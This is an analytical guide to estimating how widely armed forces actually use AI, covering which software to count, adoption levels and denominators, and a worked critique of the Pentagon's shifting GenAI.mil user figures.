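# Separating hype from real adoption when estimating military use of AI

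## What military AI adoption is and why it is easy to misjudge

Military AI is machine-learning software used by armed forces. Such software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Soldiers and civilian staff use it to identify vehicles in drone video, rank possible targets, draft documents and steer drones over the last stretch of their flight. The United States started its best-known project, Maven, in 2017 and opened a central AI office the following year. Since then, Ukraine and Russia have put AI components on drones during their war, and US planners have used AI to prepare air strikes on Iran. It is harder to establish whether any of these uses has become routine than whether they exist, and public assessments differ widely.

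In the January strategy memorandum of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US military to become an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back". Seven months later, Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, found that the force had mostly narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics (*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, 2026). Steckler judged that these tools made US strikes in Iran faster and more numerous without changing how America fights, and that drones still relied heavily on their pilots.

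Part of the gap comes from people quoting Hegseth's phrase about what the force should become as though it described the present. Most of it exists because the people who describe military AI often gain from describing it a certain way, and because they tend to treat several quite different technologies as one.

### Four kinds of software under one name

Image recognition is the oldest kind of AI in wide military use. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes Maven as software that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

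Decision support goes further by combining information from many sources and proposing what to do. One example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the same effort and now also contains large language models. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom Steckler cites, said that image recognition raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. An analyst who mistook the processing rate for the strike rate would overestimate strikes by a factor of nearly fifteen.

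Generative assistants write, summarise and answer questions. The Pentagon's platform for them, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Hegseth's memorandum describes it as a tool for all three million military and civilian staff. Such assistants are very new to the military. According to DefenseScoop's account, a December 2023 GAO report's summary of the department's warfighting AI did not include chatbots, but listed target recognition, recommendations to operators and autonomy in uncrewed systems.

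Onboard autonomy is software that runs on the vehicle. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian startup, supplies AI guidance modules for drones at $300 apiece. A typical function is terminal guidance, which, after jamming cuts the radio link, keeps a drone flying toward a target its pilot has chosen. Steckler cites a March 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, though the strikes remained imprecise.

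Evidence about one of these kinds is weak evidence about the others. Knowing that millions of office staff can open a platform in a browser doesn't help an analyst judge whether infantry trust a drone to find its own way. Staff at a regional headquarters can use Maven heavily while most battalions don't use it.

### Invention, adoption, diffusion and perceived ubiquity

An invention is the first working version of something. Adoption is one organisation's move from not using it to using it routinely, and diffusion is the spread of adoption across units, services or countries over time. Nolan Sweeney (2025), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, argues that diffusion decides who benefits. Sweeney points to the industrial revolutions, in which countries gained by putting new technology to work across many industries,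 whether or not they had led the research. Perceived ubiquity is the impression that a technology is in use everywhere, whatever its measured use.

An invented example shows how the perceived use of military AI can exceed its actual use. Suppose an army has 1,000 companies and issues a planning assistant to 20 of them. Twelve try it and drift back to their spreadsheets, while eight use it every week. The press office films one of the eight, the minister mentions the tool in a speech, and each of the eight hosts visitors from 30 other companies during the year, with no company visiting twice. By December, perhaps 950 company commanders have heard of the tool and 240 have watched it work. Most would say that the army plans with AI, yet only 0.8 percent of companies use the tool routinely. If that number triples to 24 companies the next year, the headline "Use triples" would be true, but 976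 companies would still be planning the old way. Awareness can grow faster than use because news about a few users quickly reaches many people, while each new user needs training and time to trust the tool.

Something similar happened in the US Army, though with a remotely piloted drone and not an AI system. From 2014 the Army paired Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones. Units soon began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat, because better aircraft were available in theatre. According to Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, the Army kept the pairing until 2025 and was still publishing papers praising it in 2024, months after announcing that it would end. The drones had arrived and units had trained with them, so anyone counting deliveries would have recorded a success.

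The impression that a military uses AI everywhere may be accurate. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was "in use virtually everywhere", and added that it can make mistakes. Ukraine also trained more than 50,000 drone pilots that year, and every uncrewed system there still needed at least one human operator. His statement is consistent with this need for people if AI does a small part of the work in many places. An estimate therefore has to measure how much of the work AI does as well as how widely it is used.

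### Who overstates, and why

Companies that sell military AI have the simplest motive to exaggerate. Scale AI, which competes for Pentagon work, announces a "definitive break from the past" in *Agentic Warfare*, its document about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) reports that some firms have marketed language models as ready to replace human analysts in sensitive intelligence work, while saying too little about invented answers or the clean, secure data such systems need. Sellers sometimes play down their products, and those statements deserve more weight. In January 2026, for example, the chief executive of The Fourth Law, which would profit from enthusiasm about drone swarms, called the state of swarming "overstated".

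Officials who talk about military AI are speaking to several audiences at once. A rival who believes that American forces already run on AI may act more cautiously, and has little way to check. Congress may give more money to a department that looks modern. An article in The Conversation in January 2026 called the US strategy "AI peacocking", and Abou-Elias and Hartung's *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* describes AI as partly a public-relations tool the Pentagon uses to seek tax money. These are critics' interpretations, and motive is difficult to prove, but the official language fits them. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Hegseth on "pushing all of our chips in" on AI, and in April 2026 the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*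 repeated the "AI-first" goal for that department.

A less visible incentive inside the chain of command probably matters more to an analyst because it affects the raw data. Hegseth's memorandum orders the Pentagon's AI office to set up metrics of system usage and mission impact, and makes those metrics the principal basis for future funding of AI efforts. It also requires a budget review of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI. Without lying, a commander who wants to keep an exercise funded now has a reason to put some AI in it, and a programme manager has a reason to count users generously. According to Steckler, the Army showed the same tendency with the Shadow, promoting officers who were willing to oblige and report success.

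Reporters also distort the picture because they cover events, so they write about the first use of a language model in a raid but not about a battalion that stopped opening its new software in March. Reports can also confuse units. In June 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gave the GenAI.mil figure as "users" in the headline and "daily users" in the summary beneath it. When the platform gained ChatGPT and Grok, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) used the accurate word, "access", which a hurried reader can easily take to mean use. In September, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) appeared a day apart with figures that differ by a factor of four. Both can be right, since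 someone who opens the site once in a week counts toward the larger figure and presumably not the smaller one.

### Who understates, and why

Secrecy is the obvious reason a count of military AI can be too low. The Defense Department is exempt from some of the public reporting rules, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI across agencies, and its first inventory left out all classified activities, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). For 2025, 56 federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in a government-wide inventory, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Officials told GAO that the Defense Department had reported 378 as of February 2026. Taken at face value, the two numbers put the military far behind the rest of the government, which is hard to reconcile with its head start and its budget.

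Older and newer counts aren't comparable either, because the older one counts projects and the newer one counts uses. Auditors found at least 685 AI projects in the department in 2022, most of them still in research, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022). Comparing that figure with the 378 uses counted four years later would wrongly suggest that military AI had shrunk by almost half. Classification hides failures as well as successes, so it should widen an analyst's range in both directions.

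Unofficial use leaves even less of a trace. When a staff officer pastes a paragraph into a commercial chatbot on a private phone, no contract or dashboard records it. Sweeney's brief discloses in a footnote that ChatGPT helped draft one of its sentences, but an ordinary staff memo has no such footnote. Some local activity is visible. The 25th Infantry Division has a thirteen-person workshop that builds and tests its own drones, and other divisions reportedly run experiments during field training. The amount of unseen use is unknown, but it could be large for generative assistants and is probably close to zero for image recognition on classified video.

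AI is also built into equipment that people don't usually call AI. Plumb, who once ran the Pentagon's AI office, and Horowitz, another former defence official, mention in passing that software already predicts maintenance problems on some Air Force aircraft (*Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, 2025). On warships, AI can arrive as an update to software the crew already has. During the 2024 fighting with the Houthi movement in Yemen, one US captain put off such an update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. A list of new AI purchases could miss both the update and the delay. Analysts can also overcount. American weapons had automatic target recognition and terminal guidance decades before modern machine learning, so an analyst who counts every smart function as AI will include many systems adopted in the last century.

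### What each error costs

*DoD's AI Balancing Act* gives the clearest account of the risks of misjudging military AI. Militaries that expect too much of it risk becoming overconfident, misspending money and creating new weaknesses by building unproven systems into their forces. Those that expect too little risk giving a decisive advantage to an opponent who adapts faster. The article described US adoption as "still in its infancy" and treated both risks as current for that reason. That description dates from the month GenAI.mil opened.

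In recent years, American officials have both overestimated and underestimated military adoption of drones and autonomous systems. In 2023 the Biden administration promised to field autonomous systems in the "multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months under a programme called Replicator. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, so a war planner who had relied on the promise would have lacked most of the expected systems. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre dismissed calls for more drones, saying, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." Ukraine now uses roughly 9,000 drones a day.

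People who warn of losing the lead in military AI have interests too. Plumb and Horowitz argue that adoption will decide the military AI race between the United States and China, and that the Pentagon was stuck in experimentation. They were also defending an office that Plumb had led and that the Pentagon had just demoted. Their best evidence is a command-and-control programme that reached a minimum working version in eighteen months and was deployed globally six months later, which suggests that large militaries are not always slow.

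The harm from a mistake also depends on whose adoption the analyst is judging. Overrating one's own side leads to false confidence, overrating a rival leads to panic buying and shortcuts in testing, and underrating a rival leads to surprises. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, raises a version of this last concern, that American superiority will last for shorter and shorter periods in a long war if adversaries field autonomous systems faster. Always discounting claims about AI protects against only some of these outcomes, even though it looks prudent.

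### The steps of an estimate

An estimate that takes both errors seriously goes roughly as follows.

1. Name the kind of software, the organisation and the date, and choose the adoption level in question, from announced through trialled, fielded and routinely used to built into how units are organised and fight.
2. Set every count against a denominator, the total it belongs to, such as all staff or all munitions fired.
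3. Read user counts, spending and battlefield reports for what each can show, and turn to procurement records where a military publishes little else.
4. Ask who supplied each figure and what that person gains if it looks high or low.
5. Compare the result with earlier forecasts, above all the revolution in military affairs, the 1990s claim that information technology was transforming how wars are fought.
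6. Project the spread forward, and adjust it for the organisation's ability to absorb change, which Steckler divides into eight barriers.
7. Write the forecast as a probability with a date, worded so that a stranger could later check whether it came true.

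## Deciding what to count

Nobody can estimate how widely the military uses AI without first choosing a kind of AI, an organisation, an adoption level and a denominator. Any one of these choices can change the result by a factor of ten. The right choices depend on the purpose, since a budget officer worried about wasted licences needs a different count from an intelligence analyst who wants to know how a rival's artillery finds its targets. Whoever does the counting should choose before looking at the figures, because it is easy to drift toward whichever definition supports an impressive number.

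### Which software

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the term stops being useful once people are discussing a particular system. Their concern is mostly ethical. Clearview AI, which has offered its face recognition to Ukraine, may misidentify people because of how they look, whereas Primer's software for analysing Russian speech may misunderstand a local dialect, so a criticism of one product may not apply to the other. Similarly, a count that adds a thousand soldiers with a chatbot to a thousand drones with a guidance module doesn't measure the use of either technology.

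For measuring adoption, it is better to start by counting the four kinds of military AI separately, from image recognition to onboard autonomy. It also helps to note whether the software advises people, recommends an action or carries it out. One reason to count military AI as a single category is that ministers talk about it that way, and Wood and colleagues accept that lawmakers need an umbrella term to set the scope of a rule.

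Foundation models make military uses of AI harder to sort. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) contrasts these general-purpose models, such as Claude and Gemini, with older ones trained for a single task. One foundation model can draft a leave policy in an office and summarise intelligence for a targeting team. Counting by model is convenient because a few companies supply the best-known ones, but it puts both uses in the same category. Sorting by job puts the office use under generative assistants and the targeting use under decision support.

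### How broad a definition

US law defines AI broadly. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the national AI programme cover machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" to meet objectives set by people, whether or not the systems learn from data. *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (2024), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, is broader still and lists automation and analytics as functions of military AI alongside prediction. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) is narrower. It uses "AI" to mean machine learning and separates it from conventional autonomous weapons, which typically follow fixed rules.

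The broad definition has practical advantages. Agencies collect official figures under legal definitions, so anyone comparing an estimate with those figures has to know what the law covers. Congress wrote a definition into the 2018 defence act partly because planners, budget staff and buyers across the bureaucracy needed a shared vocabulary, as Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* explains. With a broad definition, the analyst also doesn't have to find out how a secret system works inside. Its main weakness is that it includes old equipment, such as decision-support software that, as Wood and colleagues point out, dates from the 1970s.

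The narrow test is whether the software learned the relevant behaviour from data, and it works better for estimating how far AI is spreading. Three borderline cases show how to apply it.

Automatic target recognition from before deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) mostly fails the test, since much of it compares a sensor reading with stored templates. A system passes if engineers trained its classifier on labelled examples, even in the 1990s. Of two anti-tank missiles with similar jobs, one can therefore count while the other does not. Wood and colleagues list Brimstone among weapons that already make the final choice of target within limits people set in advance, and describe South Korea's Cheongeom as a newer type with AI added. Hanwha Aerospace, which makes Cheongeom, trained the missile's recognition algorithm on more than 800,000 images.

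Rule-based air defence fails, however fast or autonomous it is.

Plain data dashboards should not be counted either. A screen that shows where units are makes no prediction, so it probably falls outside even the US legal definition, though it could count as "analytics" on the Takshashila list. Platforms that mix AI with other software need to be classified function by function. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for example, combines trained models that detect vehicles with alerts triggered by rules the user has written, and an officer might use only the alerts. The platform's total user count is therefore at best an upper limit on the number of people using its AI.

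The date when the US Navy adopted AI depends on which definition is used. Its Aegis air-defence system, which first entered service on a cruiser in 1983, tracks aircraft and missiles and can recommend or launch an engagement according to rules that programmers and crews have set. Under the broad definition, the Navy adopted AI in the early 1980s, and the only question today is how much more it can add. Under the narrow definition, Aegis as built doesn't count, and most of the Navy's adoption has happened in the past decade.

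The two definitions also give different trends. Suppose a fleet has 100 warships, 90 of them with rule-based air defence, and between 2024 and 2026 the number that also carry a trained image recogniser rises from 5 to 15. The broad count stays at 90 percent, while the narrow count triples from 5 percent to 15. An official could truthfully describe this navy as saturated with AI, as a slow starter or as a rapid adopter. A separate list of the systems the narrow count excludes is worth keeping, because a rule-based system often becomes a case of adoption when its maker replaces the rules with a trained model.

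Governments also define AI to suit themselves. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel defended its use of Gospel, a system that proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets, by likening it to a glorified Excel sheet. Wood and colleagues also complain that hype attaches the term "AI" to almost any algorithm. An analyst who accepts each military's own definition will overcount AI use by those that boast about it and undercount use by those under criticism.

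### Whose adoption

"The military" can mean a whole defence department, one service, one type of unit or the forces in one theatre. Legislators fund the whole department, and rivals compare themselves with it, but it is so large that somebody in it is nearly always using the technology. If each battalion independently had a 1 percent chance of routinely using an AI tool, a force of 10 battalions would have about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one user, and a force of 500 would have a 99 percent chance. "The army uses AI" would then be almost certainly true of the larger army and probably false of the smaller one, even though their battalions are equally likely to use it.

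Counting AI use only in units of one type, such as divisional headquarters or drone companies, lets the analyst compare armies of different sizes, but it can miss AI spreading in other types of unit. For a war under way, it is better to count within a single theatre, because a force may concentrate its best software there and have little of it elsewhere.

Alliances are the hardest to count. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025), a paper for Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, reports that NATO officials acknowledge that member states apply different confidence thresholds and operating rules to their AI systems. Two members could have the same software, but one could fire on its recommendation while the other waits for a person to check it. "NATO uses AI targeting" would hide that difference, so an estimate for an alliance should count each member separately.

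### Which adoption level

The word "use" covers everything from a minister's promise to a brigade that couldn't plan an attack without its software. Five levels separate these.

| Level | What has happened | Evidence that proves it | Evidence often mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | An official or company has publicly committed a named force to a named system | A dated order, contract notice or statement naming both | A strategy that names no system; a vendor's product page |
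| Trialled | Members of the force have used the system for a limited period to see whether it works | A test report or participant's account, with unit and date | A press release about a coming trial; a demonstration by company staff |
| Fielded | The intended users have the system available, whether or not they use it | Delivery records, working accounts, units that confirm receipt | A contract award; a successful trial |
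| Routinely used | The intended users work with it regularly in their ordinary duties | Repeated use by the same people over months; the share of a task it handles | Licences, training certificates, cumulative users, one famous operation |
| Built into how units are organised and fight | The force has changed its posts, procedures and training around the system | New staffing tables and doctrine; units that have given up the old method | A strategy document; a program of record; a renamed office |

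Most mistakes come from placing a piece of evidence one level too high. The German company Helsing flew its Centaur software on a Saab Gripen fighter against another Gripen with a human pilot, and Centaur reportedly controlled both the flying and the fighting while a supervisor sat on board. This is good evidence that a company ran a trial, but no evidence that any air force has the software in its squadrons. Even careful writers make this mistake, as when Kreps writes that allied forces "fielded" a decision-support tool called ConductorOS during the 2025 exercise Talisman Sabre. By the definitions above, they trialled it, unless the units kept it afterwards.

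Technology readiness levels cause a similar error. Defence departments use them to rate technologies from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system that has worked in real operations. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, object that the scale ignores data quality and users' trust, so an AI component could reach level 7, a prototype in an operational setting, and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. The scale is also a poor measure of adoption because it rates how mature a technology is, not how many people have it, so a targeting assistant at level 9 might exist in only one copy.

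Fielding is the easiest level to prove, and analysts often stop there. Palantir delivered two of its Titan trucks, mobile ground stations with AI targeting software, to the US Army, but that count doesn't show whether the crews rely on the software. Georgetown's CSET warned in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* that some American projects would be "fielded yet rarely used". Similarly, an office software licence proves that a person may open the program, but adoption begins only when they keep using it.

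The analyst has to set a threshold for routine use. A workable rule might be that at least half of the intended users work with the system every week for three months, outside exercises. Half is arbitrary, and a quarter would work as well, provided the threshold stays the same across years and countries. The rule has to exclude exercises because a commander can order everyone to use a tool for two weeks.

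The top level is rare and takes time to become visible. According to Kreps, India deployed Akashteer, an AI-powered air-defence network, in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures for using it. A force in this position may use a system every day without reorganising anything around it. Levels can also fall, as with the Army's Shadow drones, so each rating needs a date.

### How systems arrive

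Kreps divides AI adoption into four routes, and each leaves different evidence for an analyst to count. In one of them, sanctioned programs, senior leaders sponsor and fund a system. The original Maven project took this route and went from training its algorithms to live operational use in under a year. Sanctioned programs produce many budgets, contracts and speeches, so they tend to look more advanced than they are.

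Experiments in military exercises produce press coverage and, at best, proof that a system was tried. Kreps cautions that they can overstate readiness for battle, because an exercise may lack the stress and unpredictability of fighting a real enemy.

Unofficial or "shadow" use is when units adopt commercial or open-source tools without going through formal purchasing. It can become routine without anyone announcing, trialling or fielding anything, so an analyst who requires evidence of those earlier stages will miss it. Anonymous surveys of soldiers would catch more of it than procurement records. Good cases are scarce. In Kreps's main example, an American soldier in the Pacific improved targeting by pairing a reconnaissance drone with an attack drone, which is bottom-up innovation, but nothing in the description involves AI.

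Iterative fielding means that developers change a sanctioned system while troops are fighting with it. Ukraine's Delta, a battlefield map and data system, received updates within days, and one of them added automated target recognition. People who had used Delta only as a data platform may have been using AI after that update, but a chart of Delta users over time would not show the change. Estimates of AI use should therefore record when units began to use the new function.

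### Which denominator

A count of users can usually be divided by several totals, each giving a different adoption rate. In an army of 100,000, for example, 2,000 people might examine drone imagery, with 500 of them holding accounts on an AI screening tool and 400 of those using it every week. Adoption is then 80 percent of account holders, 20 percent of imagery staff or 0.4 percent of the army.

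The account-holder figure shows whether people who get the tool find it worth using. That helps the manager who bought it, and it also makes the seller look good. The figure can fall while use grows. If the army opened 4,500 more accounts and weekly users doubled to 800, the rate would drop from 80 percent to 16. The figure for imagery staff shows how much room for growth remains, so it is usually best for forecasting. The whole army is a sensible denominator only for software that nearly anyone could use, such as a writing assistant. For a specialist tool, the rate would be only 2 percent even if everyone it was meant for used it.

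Counting the share of work done with AI gives another answer. If the busiest centres got the screening tool first, those 20 percent of imagery staff might process 60 percent of the imagery. Share of work is closest to what a commander cares about, and for weapons it is often the only sensible measure, because drones have no user accounts to count. But the total amount of work is harder to find, because armies seldom publish how many images they process or how many munitions they fire. When that total is secret, it is better to estimate a range for it than to use an exact figure for the wrong denominator.

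### When the label changes

Counting documents that mention AI became a less reliable way to track adoption in the United States in the autumn of 2026. On September 29, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". Agencies are now to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order covers the same technology because it uses the existing legal definition of AI. Older contracts, grants and regulations keep their wording unless an agency or Congress changes them, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

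On November 13 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The announcement, in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), gives the office's mission as an "SI-First" military. Existing programs and solicitations were to continue without interruption. In the announcement, Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said that "we have moved beyond experimental prototypes". That is a claim about adoption, and the new name is no evidence for it. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, notes that the change of term marks no new technological milestone. She also found that the redesigned website had dropped details of the office's priorities and structure, so the renaming also removed some evidence.

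A search for "AI" across the autumn would show a collapse, and a search for "super intelligence" would show a surge from almost nothing, even if use of the technology had not changed. The switch was also uneven. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department applied the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles but left historical records alone. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes one State Department page that introduced an initiative with the new term and then used "AI" four times, while California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term.

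Searching for both "AI" and "SI" helps, but adding the two results counts notices that use both terms twice. Suppose 100 procurement notices a month mentioned AI before the order, and afterwards 40 mention only AI, 50 only SI and 20 both. Searching for AI alone finds 60 notices, a fall of 40 percent. Adding the results of the two searches gives 130, a rise of 30 percent. Counting each notice once gives 110, a rise of 10 percent.

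Even 110 may be too high, because people apply a fashionable label to things that didn't carry it before. The renamed office also supports the War Data Platform, whose work could have fallen under "Digital" in the old title and now falls under "Super Intelligence". To measure this effect, an analyst could read a random sample of notices from before and after the break and check how many involve trained models. Tracking named systems such as Maven Smart System is safer than tracking any general term. The problem may recur, because the order also asks the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition, which could change both what the label covers and how agencies spell it.

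### Three claims turned into questions

Wood and colleagues, citing the vendor Intrafind, write that the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, already use its iFinder software. iFinder searches an organisation's own documents and adds a chatbot built on a language model. It counts as a generative assistant only for people who use the chatbot, and a clerk searching for a regulation may never open it. "The Bundeswehr" could also mean one office or the whole force. A vendor's statement that a customer uses its product supports a rating no higher than "fielded". Adoption can be measured as the share of Bundeswehr staff with iFinder accounts who ask the chatbot at least one question in every week of a given quarter.

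Vincent reports that adoption of Maven Smart System, and investment in it, "have been surging across the military this year", largely because Pentagon leaders ordered its conversion into a formal program of record. Maven is a decision-support system, and the sentence doesn't identify the organisations using it. "Surging" gives no starting point. Investment is money and a program of record is a budget status, so neither measures use. Taken alone, the claim supports counting Maven as fielded and suggests that routine use is growing. To test it, an analyst would ask what share of the Army's divisional headquarters had staff using Maven to nominate or review targets in every month from July to September 2026, excluding exercises, and how that compares with the same months of 2025.

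The third claim concerns the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, meaning a drone that can circle an area before it strikes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recounts that Russia deployed it in February 2025 and that it can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. This is a claim about onboard autonomy. The description of the V2U as an autonomous weapon comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has its own reasons to emphasise the threat. It describes what the drone can do, and a few launches in combat may be only a trial, so "trialled" is the safe rating until there is evidence of steady supply to ordinary units. Pentagon policy treats a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets itself, and as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets an operator has selected. Based on that distinction, the figure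 to estimate is the share of loitering munitions launched by Russian forces on one sector of the front in a given month that chose their own targets. Counting V2U airframes would not measure this, because a crew can launch one at a target they have already picked.

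## Reading user counts

User counts are the most plentiful public evidence on generative assistants and decision support, because any software with a login can count its users. Before using a count, an analyst has to find out what counts as a user and over what period, and either can change between two statements from the same department.

### GenAI.mil from launch to September 2026

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, is the best case to practise on because officials have released a user count almost every month. It opened on 9 December 2025. By early February 2026 it had 1.1 million unique users, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The total passed 1.2 million in late April, a defence official said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. In May it reached 1.3 million, and those users had sent more than 57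 million prompts (typed questions and instructions), according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026).

On 12 June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a think-tank audience that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*). On 23 June the Pentagon's AI office announced that over 1.6 million people "have used" GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026). The total was almost 1.7 million by 2 July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used the platform, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper).

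Most of these figures are cumulative. They include everyone who has ever used the platform, so they can only rise. If every user had stopped using the platform on 2 July, officials could still have truthfully reported 1.7 million users in September.

### Testing the June claim

Michael's claim is implausible. If 1.5 million people used the platform every day and slightly more than 1.6 million had ever opened it, around nine in ten people who tried it became daily users. That would be extraordinary for any software, and more so for this one, because many people first opened it under orders. On launch day, a pop-up on government computers read "I want YOU to use AI", and Hegseth wrote that he expected every member of the department to log in, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop he would not use it until someone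 explained which tasks it was for, and others presumably logged in once and didn't return.

The May totals also suggest that the platform had fewer than 1.5 million daily users. The 1.3 million users had sent 57 million prompts since launch, or about 44 each. Over roughly 115 working days, the platform averaged about half a million prompts a day. Daily use by 1.5 million people would require at least three times that many. Use was probably growing, so the average understates the rate in June. But even if daily prompts had risen in a straight line from zero, they would have reached only about 1 million by late May.

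Michael probably meant a cumulative total and added "every day" while speaking. He may have been including other AI tools, which would weaken the first check, but he attributed the number to launching Gemini on the department's unclassified networks. DefenseScoop left "every day" out of its headline, but the remark is probably the source of the "daily users" in Constantin's summary.

Mazol's figure of half a million near-daily users is easier to believe, though he offered it as an impression. It also fits poorly with the May totals, which would allow each of those people about one prompt a day. Someone who relies on a chatbot sends more than that. At five prompts per person, an average working day before late May had about 100,000 active users. Either daily use grew several times over during the summer, or "pretty much every day" includes people who use the chatbot twice a week. A reasonable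 estimate for the summer of 2026 is 200,000 to 500,000 users on a working day, or 6 to 17 percent of the workforce, depending on its size. The low end assumes 1 million prompts a day at five per person, and the high end is Mazol's figure.

### Three million or three and a half

Estimates of the size of the workforce differ. The War Department's February press release, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, gave 3 million personnel, as Mazol did in September, while Michael used 3.5 million.

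| Figure (2026) | What it counts | Share of 3.0 million | Share of 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million, February | Users since launch | 37% | 31% |
| 1.3 million, May | Users since launch | 43% | 37% |
| 1.5 million, 12 June | Described as daily, probably users since launch | 50% | 43% |
| 1.6 million, 23 June | Users since launch | 53% | 46% |
| 1.7 million, September | Users since launch | 57% | 49% |
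| 0.5 million, September | Near-daily users | 17% | 14% |

By September, most of the department had tried GenAI.mil only if the department is counted as 3 million people rather than 3.5 million. In June, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) used a denominator of 3.5 million and reported that adoption was still under 50 percent. A denominator of 3 million would have given exactly 50 percent.

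Contractors may account for some of the difference. The platform serves them as well as troops and civilian staff, so leaving some of them out of the denominator inflates the rate. A better denominator for a writing tool would be the number of people who work at a computer. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the Pentagon's research directorate, told DefenseScoop in April that he did not expect everyone to use the tool, because the department has "a lot of mechanics". Nobody has published the number of desk workers. If there were 2 million, half a million near-daily users would be 25 percent of them.

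### Two million users in one week

Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham reported a top defence official's figure of more than 2 million weekly users. That figure is compatible with half a million near-daily users but harder to reconcile with Mazol's total of 1.7 million, because a platform's weekly users cannot outnumber the people who have ever used it.

One explanation is that the 2 million figure counts visits, not people. Half a million people who each logged in on four days would produce 2 million visits. The other is that Mazol's total was out of date. It had barely changed since early July, even though the Pentagon announced at the end of August that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on the platform. Many new users trying them could have pushed the actual total past 2 million without being included in Mazol's figure.

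Two million people would be 57 to 67 percent of the workforce, more than the half that the earlier rule requires every week for routine use. Two million visits could come from well under half. Until the Pentagon defines the figure, the safe rating for GenAI.mil across the department is "fielded", with routine use by a minority.

### Where the 80,000 came from

Michael and Mazol both measured growth from a baseline of 80,000 users, but Michael dated that baseline to December 2025 and Mazol dated it to the start of the second Trump administration, eleven months earlier. Rogelberg's figure of 1,775 percent is the increase from 80,000 to 1.5 million users.

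Neither date fits the record of NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the Air Force released in June 2024 for the military's unclassified network. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, more than 80,000 airmen and guardians (members of the Space Force) had tried it within three months. By the time it closed in December 2025, 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it. Officials may have been quoting the early NIPRGPT number long after it was out of date. Or they may have meant active users, in which case they were comparing the old tools' active users with everyone who had ever tried the new one.

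The increase from 700,000 to 1.5 million is 114 percent. Even that baseline is probably too low, since it leaves out anyone who had used only the Army's CamoGPT or Ask Sage, two other tools that predate GenAI.mil. DefenseScoop names both tools but gives no user numbers for them.

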